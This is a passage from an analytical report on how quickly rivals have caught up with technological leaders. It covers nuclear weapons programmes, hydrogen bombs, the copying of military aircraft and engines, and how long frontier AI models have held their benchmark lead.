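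The physicists also had advantages that a real small country might have lacked. Livermore's staff competently carried out the calculations and experiments they requested. The physicists may also have been exposed to secret information, since they listed "possible security leaks" that they had noticed at the laboratory and in the published literature. Censors removed the details.

The censors also removed most of the new transcript and the list of what the physicists read. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein said he would most like to know whether the three had followed the same path as Los Alamos or found another. A different path would suggest that there are several ways to build a bomb, and that a leading country gets less protection from keeping its own method secret.

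The number of nuclear powers has grown much more slowly than Kennedy feared. In 2026, 59 years after the Nth Country Experiment ended, there were nine. Part of the reason is that treaties and alliances led some countries that could have built a bomb not to. But the experiment produced a design with only three man-years of work, so if design had been the main obstacle, we would expect many more nuclear powers.

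## How long later states took to build the bomb

Most later nuclear states took much longer than the first to build a bomb, and no country has clearly done it in less than three years. Many analysts have assumed that each new nuclear state would need less time than the one before, because the science is public and much of the equipment is for sale. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find it difficult to make bombs. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked for the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could have one in less than three years.

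In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 "dedicated" projects, those of governments that had decided to build a bomb and were not just exploring the option. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to when weapons entered service if the country did not test. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The other seven include Iran, whose outcome was uncertain when he wrote and which still had no bomb in 2026.

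The table lists the ten successes with Hymans's dates. The last column gives other start dates from Koch's 2014 dissertation, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which checks an earlier list against historical sources.

| Country | Start | First bomb | Years | Other start dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1941 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1943 |
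| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | 1941 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | none |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1956 |
| Israel | 1958 | 1973 | 15 | 1955 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | none |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 | 18 | none |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 | 1975, 1978 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 | 1968, 1982 |

By Hymans's dates, no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. He gives the project three years because he subtracts one calendar year from another, while Gordin counts three and a half. Hymans's method gives France six years, although only a little over five passed between the prime minister's decision in December 1954 and its first test in February 1960.

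South Africa is the one possible exception, because some writers think its government decided to build a bomb only in 1978, which would mean it took about a year. But Koch records that the government was already pressing its scientists in 1975 to have a test ready by the end of that year, so counting from 1978 leaves out most of the work.

The end dates are also debatable. Pakistan made highly enriched uranium in 1983, tested a bomb with a harmless core in 1986, could drop a nuclear bomb from an aircraft by 1989 and exploded one in 1998. It took between 11 and 26 years, depending on the milestone. Many historians think Israel had its first crude weapons by the war of June 1967, which would shorten its time from 15 years to nine. Hymans considers North Korea's first attempt at a test, in 2006, a failure, so he uses the second as the end date.

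### How far the slowdown depends on the list

Koch lists 24 states that decided to start a weapons programme. Her dates differ from the earlier list for 11 of them, including four that the earlier list left out. Every early starter on that list got a bomb, but on Koch's list only eight of the 16 states that started before 1970 did. The early failures include wartime Germany and Japan, and also Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. Hymans leaves out most of these because he thinks they never committed themselves. Two of the eight states that started later succeeded, so the success rate still falls, but from a half to a quarter.

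The increase in time is less certain. Combining Koch's start dates with the first bombs in the table gives an average of about 13 years for the early starters and 11.5 for the later ones. The trend reverses because Koch dates the start of North Korea's programme to 1968, which puts its 41 years in the early group. Without North Korea, the early starters averaged about nine years on Koch's dates, or seven and a half on Hymans's, and the only later successes are Pakistan, which took 18 years, and South Africa, which took five. With ten successes in all, one country can reverse the trend. The times don't show the steady gain in speed that Schelling expected, but the evidence that later states became slower is thin.

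The number of countries that launched nuclear weapons programmes is unsettled. One summary of Bleek (2017), *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, gives 17, and another published the same month gives 16. Both say that 31 countries at least explored the idea and ten acquired weapons.

### Scientists and rulers in China and Iraq

Hymans attributes the failures mainly to bad management. In what he calls *legal-rational* states, rules and a professional civil service make it hard for a leader to interfere in technical decisions. In *neopatrimonial* states, a strongman rules through personal loyalty and can overrule anyone. Nuclear projects need thousands of skilled people to do careful work for years, and he argues that they do it well when they control their own work and feel proud of it. A ruler who sets impossible deadlines or promotes flatterers destroys both that control and that pride.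 Most of the early projects were in legal-rational states, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

China looks like a counterexample, since Mao Zedong was a neopatrimonial leader. It started its programme on 15 January 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb and technical data. In June 1959, with many of the main Chinese plants half built, Moscow wrote that it would send neither (Zhang, 2024, *The short march to China’s hydrogen bomb*). Chinese scientists had to finish alone. They named their first device 596, after the year and month of the letter, and exploded it on 16 October 1964.

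Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts nine years for the Chinese effort. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, gives about half a decade, presumably counting from the end of Soviet help. Hymans credits the project's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and chose people for their expertise rather than their politics. The test came three years ahead of the original target. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, during which officials sent leading scientists to do farm work and the nuclear submarine programme suffered badly. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished the bomb before then.

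Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its bomb programme over nearly ten years but had produced no highly enriched uranium when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency later estimated that Iraq might have had a bomb by 1994 at the earliest if nobody had stopped it, and Hymans thinks even that was too generous. He and Hibbs put much of the blame on Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who took charge in May 1987. Kamel abandoned one method of enriching uranium for another, threatened scientists with unrealistic deadlines and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny.

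In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), political scientists discussing the book accepted that bad management mattered but disagreed about how much. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Iraq's scientists had produced very little from 1981 to 1987, even though Saddam had mostly left them alone. He blamed Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of technicians, and the programme's chief scientist, who chose an unproven technique and kept his staff from talking to one another. Kampani also asked why the same government had managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. Iraq's weak industry probably explains the difference better than management does, because Saddam ruled over all these programmes and the bomb was by far the hardest to make.

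Matthew Fuhrmann pointed to the Soviet Union, where Stalin's government was as personal as any on the list, yet the bomb project was the second fastest. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies and that an unusual manager can overcome them, as Nie did. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a dictatorship's success can always be attributed to protecting its scientists and its failure to meddling. Hymans's numerical measure of institutions is also, by his own account, very crude.

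### Treaties, money and foreign help

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide early projects from late ones. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. Hymans attributes only a small part of the slowdown to the treaty, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. The IAEA and Western intelligence did not know about Iraq's large programme until after the Gulf War.

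But Koch's history of individual programmes suggests that controls mattered before then. Other countries cut off nuclear assistance to India after its 1974 test, and by 1976 the Indian government had decided to slow its programme. Pakistan's prime minister sped up his country's programme in 1974 to get as far as possible before new restrictions took hold.

The treaty and American alliances probably had a larger effect on which countries tried. Michael Chase, another contributor to the roundtable, thought the countries most likely to build a bomb quickly would include American allies such as Japan and South Korea. South Korea gave up its attempt in the 1970s. If the most capable countries mostly don't try, those that do will be less capable on average, and their times will be a poor guide to how long Japan would need.

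Poverty alone does not explain the failures. By Hymans's figures, the states that built the bomb had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, in 1990 prices, while the unsuccessful ones had $5,520. Income is a poor measure of industrial capacity, though, as Libya and Iraq had oil money but few engineers.

Libya also gained little from buying nuclear technology. In 1997 it bought a complete centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, along with blueprints for a bomb, from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold his country's nuclear technology abroad. When Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in packing crates. Hymans concludes that foreign help greatly benefits well-run projects but does little for badly run ones and can even harm them. Yugoslavia, for example, sent young scientists to Western laboratories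 from the 1950s, and many of them emigrated before Tito ordered a bomb in 1974.

By contrast, *Spreading Temptation*, a study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that help with training or reactors made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The two findings are partly compatible, because Hymans's claim is mainly about how efficient the attempts were, and assistance can lead more governments to try without making each attempt faster.

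### India and deliberate delay

India took ten years from its start in 1964, even though it was the only state on Hymans's list that had already separated some plutonium when it began. Hymans cites it as a poor country with a strong civil service, inherited from British rule, that let its scientists lead. That may be why the work went well, but it does not explain why it took so long. According to Koch, the government decided to carry out an explosion only in 1972, so India's leaders spent most of the ten years keeping the option open. They called the 1974 test a "peaceful" explosion, and Koch dates the order to develop deliverable weapons to 1984.

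North Korea also froze its programme for most of the decade after 1994, which accounts for about eight of its 29 years. Pakistan slowed down in 1989 because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack. Using statistical models of such decisions, Koch found that governments with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to speed up a programme, and that those with independent nuclear agencies were more likely to. Having a rival with nuclear weapons or an interest in them made a state much more likely to start a programme, but in her case studies of Pakistan and Brazil it did not determine how fast the programme then moved.

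Hymans's list has twelve projects besides those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Five of the twelve succeeded, taking between five and 29 years, with a median of 15 (Israel). The five great powers took between three and nine years. All these times are counted from the decision to build, but how long a monopoly lasts depends as much on how long other countries take to make that decision. India exploded its first bomb 29 years after the Trinity test, and for 19 of those years it had no bomb project.

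The averages are therefore a fair guide to middling powers that want the bomb but do not urgently need it. Such countries take ten years or more and often give up. The averages are a much weaker guide to a rich, well organised and frightened rival, because hardly any country of that kind tried after 1970.

### The American lead in hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which needs a temperature that only a fission bomb can produce. Early designers in several countries considered the same three arrangements. The *classical Super* used a fission bomb to heat liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but it does not work because the fuel loses energy faster than it produces it. The *layer cake* puts alternate shells of uranium and fusion fuel inside a single bomb, which works, but its power is limited. In the *two-stage* design, radiation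 from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before it burns, and designers can make this second charge almost as large as they like. Most historians use the name "true hydrogen bomb" only for the two-stage design.

The United States exploded the first two-stage device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a "layer cake", a single-stage design that also used fusion, nine months later. The length of the American lead depends on whether the Soviet device counts as a hydrogen bomb.

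| Definition | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test that burned fusion fuel | May 1951 | 12 August 1953 | 2 years, 3 months |
| First large thermonuclear test of any design | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage device | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |
| First two-stage device compact enough for a bomber | 1 March 1954 | 22 November 1955 | 1 year, 9 months |
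| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | 6 months behind |

The nine-month figure understates the Soviet lag, because the Soviet layer cake yielded about 400 kilotons and the American device more than ten megatons. But the American device weighed some 80 tons with its refrigeration plant and could not have been used in war, whereas an aircraft could have carried the layer cake. The fairest figure is three years for mastery of the principle and a little under two for a usable weapon. Both are shorter than the four years of the fission monopoly. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had reactors, plutonium and a large trained workforce, which it had lacked in 1945.

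The Americans had also waited. President Truman ordered urgent work on the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet fission test and announced the decision on 31 January 1950. Koch attributes part of the delay to the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from Groves after the war and had no single head who could press its case.

### From the first fission bomb to the first hydrogen bomb

China moved from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the other four great powers. The table counts two-stage designs for all five.

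| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years, 2 months |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years, 1 month |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years, 3 months |
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years, 3½ months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years, 6 months |

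Two of these dates are open to argument. Britain tested a two-stage device in May 1957 that was far less powerful than its designers wanted, and counting it would shorten the British interval by six months. Counting the layer cake would shorten the Soviet interval to just under four years, still much longer than China's.

The date of China's first hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. Zhang reports that the responsible ministry defined a hydrogen bomb as one with a yield above a megaton and more than 30% of it from fusion. By that definition, China succeeded on 17 June 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic test. Its test of December 1966 was a trial of the principle and yielded only about 120 kilotons. The American device of 1952 would not meet this definition either, because about three-quarters of its yield came from fission.

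The Chinese interval is short partly because work on the fission and hydrogen bombs overlapped. In December 1960, nearly four years before the first fission test, the ministry set up a separate group to study fusion, to avoid distracting the bomb designers. The physicist Yu Min joined it the next month, and it grew to almost 40 people. The hydrogen bomb took six years from the group's founding.

Foreign information helped China's hydrogen bomb designers less than they had hoped. They began with the Soviet layer cake design, which they may have learned about before the Soviet experts left, and spent about a year finding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They then got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. The only clue they found was one sentence that mentioned a "brilliant idea" of the physicist Edward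 Teller without describing it. Photographs were more useful, because the designer Zhou Guangzhao noticed that many foreign warheads were long cylinders, which suggested that the layer cake, a sphere, was the wrong model. More than ten years after the first American test, the principle of the hydrogen bomb was still secret enough that China had to discover it independently.

After China's first fission test, the minister in charge, Liu Jie, told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou said five was too many, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In February 1965 the ministry set a target of 1968, which Liu said would make China the fastest of the nuclear states. The designers found a workable principle for the bomb that autumn in Shanghai.

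The differences between countries are smaller when measured from each government's decision. The United States took two years and nine months from Truman's announcement, Britain took about three years and five months from its June 1954 decision, and China took just under two years from the approval of its target.

France tested its first fission bomb more than four years before China did, but tested its first hydrogen bomb 20 months after China. Both countries knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so that knowledge cannot explain why China was faster.

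## Studies of imitation across many technologies

The lags in the case histories come from a handful of devices, nearly all from one decade, and from governments that were at war or expected to be. Economists have studied much larger samples of ordinary inventions, but they rarely measure the time until a monopoly ended.

### How quickly rival firms find out

In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to examine how fast their technical information reached competitors. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail what a new product was and how it worked.

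Both periods end when the rival learns something, which may be long before it has its own version. In 1981 Mansfield and two colleagues estimated that imitating a product cost about two-thirds as much as developing the original. Suppose that copying also takes two-thirds of the time, and that the original took three years. A rival that hears of the decision after 15 months and starts at once finishes three months behind. One that waits for details of the finished product, a year after it appears, finishes three years behind. On these assumptions, the length of the lead depends mainly on whether the rival trusts the early news enough to spend money on it, which Stalin did not in the winter of 1941.

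Patents gave the leaders little protection in some industries. In a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), managers in semiconductors and computers rated patents far below a head start and the *learning curve*, the improvement that comes from having made more of something. Mansfield estimated that patents raised the cost of copying electronic products by only 7%. This makes it easier to compare firms in these industries with armies, since patents do not stop enemies from copying weapons.

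It takes longer for other people to start building on an idea. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces citations in the United States and finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* finds that Japanese firms developed products more quickly and cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm.

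None of these studies covers secret weapons. Rivals can buy a company's product and take it apart, but a government can keep a weapon in its own hands, as the Allies did with the proximity fuze. Imitation lags are therefore probably shorter for commercial products than for secret weapons. But states also spy on a scale that few firms would attempt, and Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb before the first one exploded.

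### How long countries take to adopt an invention

Countries have adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, according to Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). The paper covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, in fields including transport, telecommunications, computing and health care. The 2008 draft gave 47 years, a figure that still circulates.

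There is seldom a record of the year a technology reached each country, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from how much people used it in later years. A graph of use over time typically rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve starts further to the right in a country that adopts the technology late, and lies lower in one that never uses it much. They used a model to separate the two effects and measured the lag by the shift to the right.

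Studies of larger samples of technologies give similar estimates. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin's follow-up with Martí Mestieri, gives 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, adds newer computing and energy technologies and gives 41 years for 31 technologies.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* and found that gaps between countries' levels of use narrowed by an average of 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Gaps narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

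These averages are a poor guide to how long a leader stays alone, because a monopoly ends with the first follower and the average also counts later ones. For example, by Hymans's dates, the nine countries that followed the United States got the bomb an average of 27 years after 1945, but the American monopoly lasted four years.

A country also counts as having adopted a technology if it only imports it. Buying a telephone exchange takes much less skill than making one, and no country sells atomic bombs.

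The choice of inventions also biases the results. Economists can only trace inventions that spread widely enough to leave statistics in many countries. This excludes inventions that their owners kept secret until they were obsolete, and those that rivals tried to copy but gave up on, as seven of Hymans's governments had done or seemed likely to do with the bomb. The samples therefore omit the longest monopolies. They also omit inventions that failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a follower's effort would be wasted.

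### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons technology spreads more slowly than it used to, even if civilian technology spreads faster. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, start from the "advantage of backwardness", the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers can catch up cheaply by borrowing from the leaders. They think rising powers had this advantage in weapons before the First World War and have since lost most of it.

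In their account, copying is cheaper than inventing only under two conditions. The follower must already have the factories, laboratories and skilled people to use a foreign design (*absorptive capacity*), and the leader's know-how must reach the follower before the weapon is out of date.

Both conditions were easy to meet when weapons were simple. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, entered the aircraft engine business during the First World War and was producing a good engine within a year. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 needed about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 needs 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Engineers find these faults by testing, and much of what they learn never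 appears in the drawings.

The required precision also now exceeds what ordinary industry can achieve. A stealth aircraft returns very little radar echo, but three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from its surface can spoil the effect. The Soviet Union learned from the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

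The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 made every earlier battleship obsolete, and Germany matched it in three to five years. At Jutland in 1916 the two fleets had almost the same hit rate, 2.45% for British shells and 2.3% for German ones. China had much less success in matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, although Chinese hackers had taken some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China had also obtained the wreck of an earlier stealth aircraft, shot down over Serbia in 1999.

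The table compares the lags for the *Dreadnought* and the F-22 with those of the 1940s. The lags for the *Dreadnought* and the F-22 start when the original entered service, and the others start when the rival obtained an example.

| Device | Start | Rival's version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* battleship | 1906 | Comparable German battleships | 3 to 5 years |
| Magnetron radar | 1943 | First 35 German sets | 17 months |
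| B-29 bomber | 1944 | Soviet copies in large numbers | about 5 years |
| Nene jet engine | 1947 | Soviet copies in squadrons | at most 2 years, 7 months |
| F-22 fighter | 2005 | Chinese J-20 in service | 12 years |

Lags did not grow steadily between 1906 and 1949, though the longest lag of the 1940s was for the most complicated device, the B-29, as the Gillis would expect. The 12-year lag for the F-22 is a minimum, because the Gillis do not accept the J-20 as its equal.

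The two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany had been building battleships for over a decade by 1906, and it had Krupp, whose six-inch armour plate was about as good as eight inches of British plate. By the 1990s, the only combat aircraft China had produced were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The political scientist Robert Farley also suggested that the *Dreadnought* may have been an unusually easy kind of innovation to copy. The Gillis answer this objection in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019).

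Their best reply to the first objection is Japan's F-2 fighter, which they mention only briefly. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was rich, led the world in many high technologies and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet the F-2 was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much. Because Japan had both the industry and American help, the F-2 is better evidence than the J-20 that modern fighters are hard to copy.

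The Gillis' figures for what China saved are less convincing. They put its cost advantage at 14 to 20%, but they quote prices of 100 to 120 million dollars for a J-20 and 143 million for an F-22, a difference of 16 to 30%. These are also prices per aircraft, while a copier should save most on development. Both fighters took about 20 years from the start of the project to service. The Gillis conclude that imitation saved no time, but China started much further back than the United States and would surely have taken longer without foreign technology.

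### Fighter engines since the Nene

Engines are the strongest part of their case. Soviet industry copied the Nene in under three years, but China, which first got access to a Western turbofan in the 1970s, was still having trouble with fighter engines some forty years later. A turbofan is a jet engine whose turbine also drives a large fan, which saves fuel by pushing extra air around the hot core.

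Much of the difference lies in the turbine blades. The Soviet copies of the Nene worked well enough with a worse alloy than the British one, but in a modern fighter engine the gas entering the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades don't melt because cool air flows through narrow passages inside them and a ceramic coating shields the surface. Makers also grow each blade as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals.

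Tolerances have tightened too. A change of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a spinning part and its casing can noticeably affect how the whole engine runs. The Gillis argued in The Washington Post that China had not yet mastered the materials or the machining.

The leading firms also have decades of test results. Many faults appear only after hundreds of hours of running, and a buyer who takes an engine apart cannot see which designs failed before the final one. Reliability matters more than it did in 1949 because, as The Diplomat points out, even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

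China's record shows how hard imitation can be. In 2004 it broke a licence agreement with Russia and began building its own version of the Su-27 fighter. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's. The first Soviet copies of the Nene seem to have needed one after about 25 hours, but the Soviet air force could accept this because jet engines were new everywhere. By 2004 a 30-hour engine was far worse than those China could buy from Russia.

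China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2015, an advanced engine meant for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test. The J-20 entered service in 2017 with an older, weaker Chinese engine, and three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 had gone back to Russian engines. The Gillis cite specialists who judged Chinese engines to be one to two generations behind the leaders and unlikely to catch up soon.

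That forecast now looks too pessimistic. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, and photographs from 2023 appear to show one flying with the advanced engine designed for it. If so, it flew 18 years after the F-22 entered service with an engine of the same class. A newer Chinese fighter, the J-36, was in flight tests in August 2026, according to *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a firm that sells jet flights. A prototype can fly with engines that would wear out too fast for a squadron, so these sightings do not establish how long Chinese engines last.

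### Know-how that can be lost

If skill is held mainly by people, a country can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work for long enough, perhaps two generations, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. The designers' successors would have the textbooks and even the drawings, but would have to repeat much of the original learning.

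The two sociologists draw part of their evidence from wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand people. The sociologists also draw on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, which MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. The designers insisted that computer simulations, some with up to a million lines of code, could not replace the judgement they had formed by comparing predictions with test explosions. By the sociologists' count, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

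The third piece of evidence is the spread of the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary, points out that the Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the Trinity bomb and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because both countries had to wait for plutonium, so the dates show little about how hard the design was. The interviews have a different weakness, since experts whose laboratories faced a test ban had reason to stress that nobody could replace them.

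The Gillis give a better example, a material codenamed Fogbank that the United States had made for its warheads in the 1980s. When the country needed more, it found few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Recovering the skill took ten years and more than $90 million. The United States had invented the material itself, so access and secrecy were not obstacles.

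MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that the need for know-how makes a weapon impossible to copy. They concede that later builders know roughly how hard the task is, that useful skills can come from civilian nuclear power, and that a simpler route to a crude bomb may exist. The Nth Country Experiment supports the first point, but it stopped at a paper design, and most of the skills MacKenzie and Spinardi describe come from building and testing.

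### The argument that openness speeds imitation

Many analysts think that trade, civilian electronics and hacking have made weapons easier to copy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom the Gillis quote, warns that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as armed forces use more commercial products. Others argue that countries can copy software quickly because doing so doesn't require a huge industrial base. Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, feared that hacking could lead to the greatest transfer of wealth in history.

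China's armed forces are the main evidence for this view. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, credits most of their current capabilities to the strategy of absorbing foreign technology, though it lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the strategy's limits. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the congressional commission USCC in January 2014, held that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle for Chinese arms makers. Foreign investment had taught Chinese factories to produce to a higher standard, which made the foreign designs more useful. Later engine failures suggest that the testimony was too sweeping.

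Trade can also supply machines that spies cannot. In the 1980s the Soviet Union overcame its difficulty in making quiet propellers by buying advanced milling machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, in breach of Western export rules.

The two sides partly measure different things. The Gillis ask how long a rival takes to equal the best weapon in the world, while their opponents ask how long it takes to get a good one. A state willing to stay ten or fifteen years behind the leader can gain a great deal from foreign designs, and Farley's point that China trails only the United States in stealth is compatible with both positions. The Gillis also accept that some weapons for countering advanced forces, such as missiles, are comparatively cheap and simple. A rival can therefore make a leader's fighters less useful without building one as good, much as the Luftwaffe recovered from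 chaff by changing its tactics.

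## How long leads in AI have lasted

Since early 2024, the best publicly available AI model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks. Researchers can date these leads more exactly than leads in radar or jet engines, because developers release each model on a known day and outsiders can run the same tests on all of them. But outsiders usually cannot test unreleased models.

### First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index

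The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks, into one score. For a study published in July 2026, Epoch AI took each model that had outscored every earlier one and counted the days until a higher-scoring model came out.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had taken first place after GPT-4. The table lists the six longest stays in first place. The last column is calculated from the release dates.

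| Model | First place from | Days | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

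Three of the six stays in first place ended because OpenAI replaced its own model, so companies have led for longer than the seven-week median suggests. OpenAI led for 194 days with o1-mini and then o1. It seems to have led for another five months in 2025, from o3-pro in June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

Some of the changes at the top are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro scored half a point higher than GPT-5, and the margin of error on each score is several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, but acknowledges that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

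The lead kept changing quickly after the study ended. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The same month the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score, but trailed Fable 5.2 by three points on an index from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

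Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, while a *closed* model stays on computers its developer controls. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is roughly how long a few companies control a capability before it becomes available to everyone. This lag is usually longer than the leading model's lead over its nearest rival, which is normally also closed.

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors the open models, because one counted as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. When the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. An earlier study found an average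 lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days from when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model and 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. A lag is shortest on the day of release and grows until a better open model appears, so release-day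 figures are lower than averages over every day, such as Epoch AI's.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from June, extended the trend on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Doubleword doubted this forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

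Reports from November 2026 disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described a narrowing gap, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap could grow to nine months if Chinese companies found it harder to get chips and to train on the output of American models. It listed scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the main Artificial Analysis index. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and one financial benchmark is weak evidence of a general trend. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of the test, which may explain some of Kimi's low score.

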